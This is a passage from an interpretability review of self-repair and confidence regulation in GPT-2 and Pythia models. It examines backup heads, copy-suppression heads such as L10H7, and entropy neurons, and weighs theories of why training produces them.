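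The same example shows that a backup can be dormant in the intact model and still follow the affine law, which makes the two accounts less different. If *q* falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution, 1 − *q*, rises in a straight line from zero. In the terms of the dose study, its slope is −1 and its resting contribution is zero. The law still excludes a backup that does not respond to small reductions in the signal and switches on only after larger ones.

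In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how much their importance changes when the name movers are removed separates the backup heads from the rest with a score of 0.94. Ranking them only by their importance after the removal gives 0.76. Removing other sets of three heads instead, matched for depth and the size of their effect, lowers the score to about 0.40, which is no better than chance. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. Holding the normalization scales fixed raises the score to 0.98, so rescaling does not produce the result.

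The eight top-ranked heads also account for much of the repair. Fixing their outputs at their pre-ablation values lowers the logit difference after the ablation by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backup heads and 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varies widely. The ranking is less informative elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, it agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was 0.12.

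This method tends to miss release. Suppose a copy-suppression head lowers the answer's logit by 1.0 in the intact model and by 0.4 after the ablation. If we ignore the weighting, its squared effect falls from 1.00 to 0.16, so the head gets a negative score even though it has offset 0.6 logits of damage. A backup head whose support rises from 0.2 to 0.6 logits gets a positive score, though it offsets only 0.4 logits. The ranking is therefore suited to finding heads that gain importance, but not to comparing how much self-repair comes from those heads with how much comes from weaker suppression.

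The method also does not establish that GPT-2's backup heads switch on, because comparing two conditions cannot distinguish a threshold from a gradual response. The backup heads contributed more as more name movers were removed. Together with the dose study, this favors a graded response in the backup heads that respond at all. Neither result explains why training produced backup heads, which matters because they account for more of the repair than release does in GPT-2 XL and some Pythia models.

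### Unfinished tasks and self-repressing heads

Rushing and Nanda suggest that a backup head may act because no earlier head has completed its task. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, an early component writes a signal that a task is needed, and several later heads can perform it. The first to do so probably also writes a signal that the task is complete, so ablating that head leaves only the first signal, and the next head performs the task. They report that the IOI backup heads begin to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports the hypothesis. But this intervention also removes everything written by the layers in between, so it does not isolate a completion signal. As evidence against the hypothesis, they note that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, and that some circuits are too complex for several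 layers to repeat.

Their other evidence comes from heads they call self-repressing. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads and ran the model again. In GPT-2 medium, this reduced the direct effect of head L21H1, and the reduction grew in proportion when they added three or five times the output. Other heads were self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect increased, and some showed a mixture of both.

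Rushing and Nanda interpret the reduction in L21H1 as a possible sign that the head's output marks its task as done. The experiment shows only that an otherwise intact head responds in a graded way to a signal like its own. In normal use L21H1 does not receive its own output as input, so this sensitivity matters only if earlier heads write something similar. If they do, ablating one of them should make L21H1 contribute more. The experiment only added signal, so it did not test that prediction.

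## Whether calibration pressure is why these components form

Copy-suppression heads and entropy neurons restrain confidence in trained models, but this does not explain why training produced them. A component can form for one reason and later lower the loss in another way. For example, head L10H7 of GPT-2 small suppresses related forms of a copied word as well as the word itself, and McDougall and colleagues point out that this behavior may have developed only after the head formed. They set out to explain what the head does and say they do not know why such heads exist. Answering that question requires evidence from training, such as the order in which components appear. Two studies from 2026 provide such evidence for negative heads, but for entropy neurons the case still depends mostly on an argument about the size of their weights.

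### Three theories of negative heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative, and propose a test for each.

The overconfidence theory holds that negative heads form to prevent extremely confident predictions, which raise the loss much more when wrong than they lower it when right. To test this, researchers could look at the text on which a negative head lowers the loss most, preferably using checkpoints saved while the head was forming. If the theory is right, the model should have been nearly certain of a wrong token on that text.

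The naive-copying theory starts from the fact that most English words become more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared in it. Early heads could make crude use of this by predicting earlier words again, and negative heads would then form to cancel the copies that don't fit. One such copy is the second "love" that GPT-2 small predicts after "All's fair in love and". If this theory is right, negative heads should form at around the same time as the heads that copy.

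The tied-embedding theory applies only to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The residual stream begins as the current token's embedding. If that vector reaches the output unchanged, it adds roughly

*w*ₜ · *w*ₜ / *S* = ‖*w*ₜ‖² / *S*

to the current token's own logit. This number is always positive, so the model starts with a tendency to predict that every token will immediately repeat. A negative head could cancel this tendency by attending from each token to itself and lowering that token's logit. The proposed test is to check whether negative heads attend in this way early in training.

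### How L10H7 affects calibration

The main evidence for the overconfidence theory comes from a trained model, GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream and recorded how the entropy of the prediction changed. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected, because predicting text means concentrating probability on a few tokens. L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and the negative heads L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

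A head can raise entropy without improving calibration, so they also built a measure of overconfidence from the model's calibration curve. This curve gives, for each probability *p*, the fraction *a*(*p*) of predictions made with that probability that turn out to be right. Perfect calibration means that *a*(*p*) = *p*. Let *d*(*p*) = *a*(*p*) − *p* be the model's deviation from this line, and let *o*(*p*) be the deviation of a model that is always absolutely certain. Their description corresponds to

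overconfidence = ∫ *d*(*p*) *o*(*p*) d*p* / ∫ *o*(*p*)² d*p*

The result is 1 for a perfectly overconfident model, 0 for a perfectly calibrated one and negative for one that is underconfident overall. A miscalibrated model can also score 0, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others.

A head's own effect is the change in the metric when its direct contribution is removed, divided by the metric's original value, with the sign reversed. For example, if removing a head raised the metric from 0.10 to 0.15, its effect would be −50%. L10H7 lowers overconfidence more than any other head. The other two negative heads also lower it, but most heads raise it.

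One sentence in the paper contradicts this result. According to that sentence, removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would mean that the head normally increases confidence. The sentence and a figure caption reporting the opposite both appear in the 2023 preprint by McDougall and colleagues and in the version published in 2024.

The caption is almost certainly right. Removing the head lowers the entropy, which makes the model more confident, and raises the average loss. The model could become underconfident only if its accuracy rose more than its confidence, which is hard to reconcile with a higher loss. The sentence may have resulted from overlooking the reversed sign.

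Under the caption's interpretation, the calibration result fits the overconfidence theory, but it fits other explanations too. A head that formed to cancel bad copies would also make the model less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration could be incidental, in which case "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads".

### Tied embeddings and function words

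Tied embeddings cannot be the general explanation, because Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and still contain copy-suppression heads. As evidence for the theory, McDougall and colleagues note that the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models, which all use a shared matrix. But on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Gupta and colleagues measured stronger standing suppression in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2 XL, which has a shared matrix. A shared matrix is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong suppression. It could still contribute in some models, since Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL also differ in size and training data.

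The function words that L10H7 largely fails to suppress might have helped to choose between the theories. In a random sample of weakly suppressed tokens, McDougall and colleagues again found many connectives and few nouns. They conclude that all three theories can account for this:

- Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which might make the model less confident when it predicts them.
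- Seeing "of" once says little about whether it will appear again, so early heads have no reason to copy it.
- A shorter vector has a smaller ‖*w*ₜ‖², so a shared matrix gives these words less of a push to repeat themselves.

The explanation based on confidence is the least closely tied to the pattern, because a shorter vector does not prevent confident predictions, and a model that is rarely confident about a word can still be overconfident about it. The naive-copying theory explains the pattern more directly, through how the words behave in text, but nobody has tested whether models ever copied these words too much during training.

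### Copying develops before suppression

Saved checkpoints allow a more direct test of the naive-copying theory. Tigges and colleagues followed the heads involved in IOI through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion. Copy-suppression heads emerged over the same period, though how quickly they formed and how strong they became varied between models. This agrees with the prediction that copying and suppression develop together, but the main Pythia checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, which is too far to establish a precise order.

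Dahiya and Blondin found a stage of training at which the copying is already harmful and the later suppression is almost absent. Early in training, Pythia models assign the repeated name in IOI prompts a higher probability than the correct one. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranks the correct name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text is falling steadily. The same dip below 50% occurred in all nine additional training runs they examined, each with a different random seed, data order or starting weights.

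They identified heads that contribute to the wrong preference and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This improved the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in 410M and 0.38 in 1B. When they changed the name only at its first mention, where these heads read it, the heads raised the new name's logit instead. The heads therefore copy a particular name rather than raising the repeated name's logit for some other reason.

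Next, they found the head that most lowers the model's prediction of the repeated name at the end of training, and looked at it earlier in training. At the low point, this head pays little attention to the name's second mention. They then copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

| Pythia model | Head's attention at the low point | Head's attention at the end of training | Logit difference at the low point | Logit difference with the transplanted head | Share of total later improvement |
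|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.9% | 93% | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 6.2% | 34% | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% |
| 1B | 1.4% | 53% | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% |

In all three models, transplanting one head makes the early model prefer the right name on average. The early model therefore already supplied the inputs that the head needs, and suppression would have helped on this task before it developed. In Pythia-160M, the head's attention reached 85% only a thousand steps after the low point, as the model began to recover.

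Tracing one head back through training can miss others that suppressed the name earlier and later stopped. Heads in this model do change roles, as Tigges and colleagues found when head 4.6 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and lost this function at about 30 billion. The traced head's strong attention to a repeated name also does not show whether it responds to a prediction of that name, as L10H7 does, or to the repetition itself.

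Two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs show a similar order. At step 1,500, information about the repetition was already harmful, but replacing the output of the future suppressing head had almost no effect. At the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that these models contain the same copying heads as Pythia.

The order fits the naive-copying theory but does not show that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model can predict the repeated name, or that something in the training data determines the order. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to change the data or interfere with copying during training, then check whether suppression still develops.

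### An overshoot in the middle layers

Gupta and colleagues looked for an error that suppression might correct. They applied the logit lens after each layer of the trained Pythia models and averaged the logit difference over many IOI prompts. In the four models from 410M to 2.8B, the difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, a pattern they call an overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it is highest at the output. They hypothesize that smaller models form the answer less precisely and rely on later suppression to correct the excess.

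To see whether the overshoot and suppression develop together, they examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia-410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B on 2,000 prompts. If *s*ₗ is the average logit difference after layer *l*, and *s*_L is its value after the last layer, the size of the overshoot is

maxₗ *s*ₗ − *s*_L

Gupta and colleagues selected copy-suppression heads separately at each checkpoint, using the heads' weights and their behavior on the prompts. Standing suppression broadly followed the overshoot. Both increased in some periods, leveled off or declined after an earlier rise in others, and stayed weak in some cases. They call this consistent with their hypothesis but not proof, because they observed the checkpoints without intervening in training.

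The two quantities are also partly linked by arithmetic, because whatever a head subtracts after the peak contributes to the fall from the peak to the output. If the difference peaks at 5.0, and then copy-suppression heads subtract 1.1 and everything else adds 0.4, the final difference is 4.3 and the overshoot is 0.7. Without the suppression, the difference would have risen to 5.4, with no overshoot. Stronger suppression can therefore increase the measured overshoot, whatever caused the suppression to develop. Earlier layers may also learn to favor the answer more strongly because later heads will subtract from it, which would reverse the proposed direction of causation.

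Copy suppression does not explain the whole fall either. Part of it comes from how the logit lens rescales the residual stream at each layer, and other components also contribute. Pythia-1B and 1.4B both overshoot, yet the copy-suppression heads examined in their final versions barely reduced their suppression when the heads that retrieve the answer failed.

The overshoot disappears when the researchers compare the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name. By this measure, the correct name gains until the last layer in all six models. In the four models with an overshoot, then, the correct name keeps rising relative to the average of the other tokens after the peak, but the repeated name rises faster and narrows the gap. We would not expect this if the later layers were mainly suppressing the correct name.

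An overshoot in the logit difference is also not evidence of overconfidence, because the correct name continues every IOI prompt and no amount of confidence in it would be too high within this set. To test for overconfidence, researchers would have to measure how often middle-layer predictions of the same strength are right on ordinary text. The calibration account would have much more direct support if those predictions were overconfident and suppression grew fastest at the checkpoints where they were most overconfident.

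### Weight decay and entropy neurons

The theories about negative heads do not cover entropy neurons. The main clue to why entropy neurons exist is their large output weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues infer that these neurons are probably important for performance. They also note that training preserves the unembedding's effective null space, even though this reduces what the model can express.

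In the simplest form of weight decay, training minimizes *L* + (λ/2)‖*v*‖², where *L* is the prediction loss, *v* is a neuron's output vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a minimum, a slight change in the length of *v* must leave the total unchanged. This requires

−*v* · ∇*L* = λ‖*v*‖²

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to *v*. The left side is the rate at which the prediction loss would fall if the vector grew in proportion to its length. For a vector three times as long as another, this rate must be nine times as high. Large weights at a minimum are therefore evidence that the neuron lowers the loss, although the optimizers used for language models make the exact balance more complicated.

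This argument does not show how the neuron lowers the loss. The evidence that it does so by regulating confidence comes from the experiments that held the LayerNorm scale fixed or limited the neurons' activations. The argument also depends on training having reached a balance, because weight decay acts slowly and a neuron could keep large weights for some time after they stopped being useful.

In the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 medium that Baroni and colleagues made, the top entropy neurons kept their large weights after losing their effect. This shows that large weights alone do not prove a current function, but it does not refute the argument, because fine-tuning is short compared with the original training. Even in the original model, ablating these neurons barely changed the loss. Nobody seems to have calculated whether such a small average benefit could keep the weights this large, which depends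 on the strength of the weight decay.

The argument also does not apply to Llama-3-8B, where the likely entropy neurons have unusually small weights. The directions that the unembedding ignores may have another use. Stolfo and colleagues cite work by Nicola Cancedda that links these directions to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. Entropy neurons could be using directions that training preserved for attention sinks.

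The timing somewhat supports the idea that the prediction loss produced entropy neurons. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, so these neurons must have formed during pretraining, when the models were learning only to predict text. No published study seems to have tracked entropy neurons through pretraining. Checkpoints could show whether they appear just after induction heads make the model confident on repeated text, as we would expect if calibration pressure produced them.

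### What would follow if the theory is right

If calibration pressure produces these components, self-repair through release needs no separate explanation. The theory also predicts that release is absent early in training and grows as suppression develops. In Pythia-160M at step 2,000, for example, the later suppressing head should have almost no suppression to release. Researchers could test this by ablating copying heads at successive checkpoints.

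The same would hold if negative heads formed to cancel naive copying. Release requires only a head that suppresses a signal and suppresses it less when the signal weakens, regardless of why the head formed. Which theory is right therefore matters more for predicting which models will develop suppressing components than for explaining why an existing component reduces the effect of an ablation.

### Separating naive copying from overconfidence

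The two theories often describe the same error. If a model gives copied names a probability of 90% when they are right 70% of the time, it is both copying too readily and overconfident, and the loss pushes the name's logit down by the same amount under either description. Studying L10H7 can't distinguish the theories either. The head suppresses tokens it attends to, which are always already in the text, so any overconfidence it corrects will look like a copying error.

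The theories differ most clearly when a bad copy has a low probability. At the low point of Pythia-160M, the repeated name had an average probability of only 2.4%, against 1.2% for the correct name. Removing a wrong token with a probability of 2.4% lowers the loss by only about 0.02 nats, yet strong suppression developed within the next thousand steps. This counts against the idea that suppression forms only in response to near-certain mistakes, though the head may have formed in response to more confident copies elsewhere in the training text.

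The result does not rule out calibration pressure in a broader sense, because even 2.4% is too high if the repeated name almost never comes next in such sentences. In that broader sense, any systematic copying error is also a calibration error within some set of contexts, so the two theories are no longer distinct.

An experiment could test whether copy-suppression heads form because the model is generally overconfident or because it makes errors in particular contexts. Researchers could train a small model with an added step that adjusts the overall confidence of its predictions but cannot tell good copies from bad ones. If copy-suppression heads still formed, general overconfidence would not be necessary to produce them. If they didn't form, or were much weaker, that would be causal evidence for the overconfidence theory, which it now lacks.
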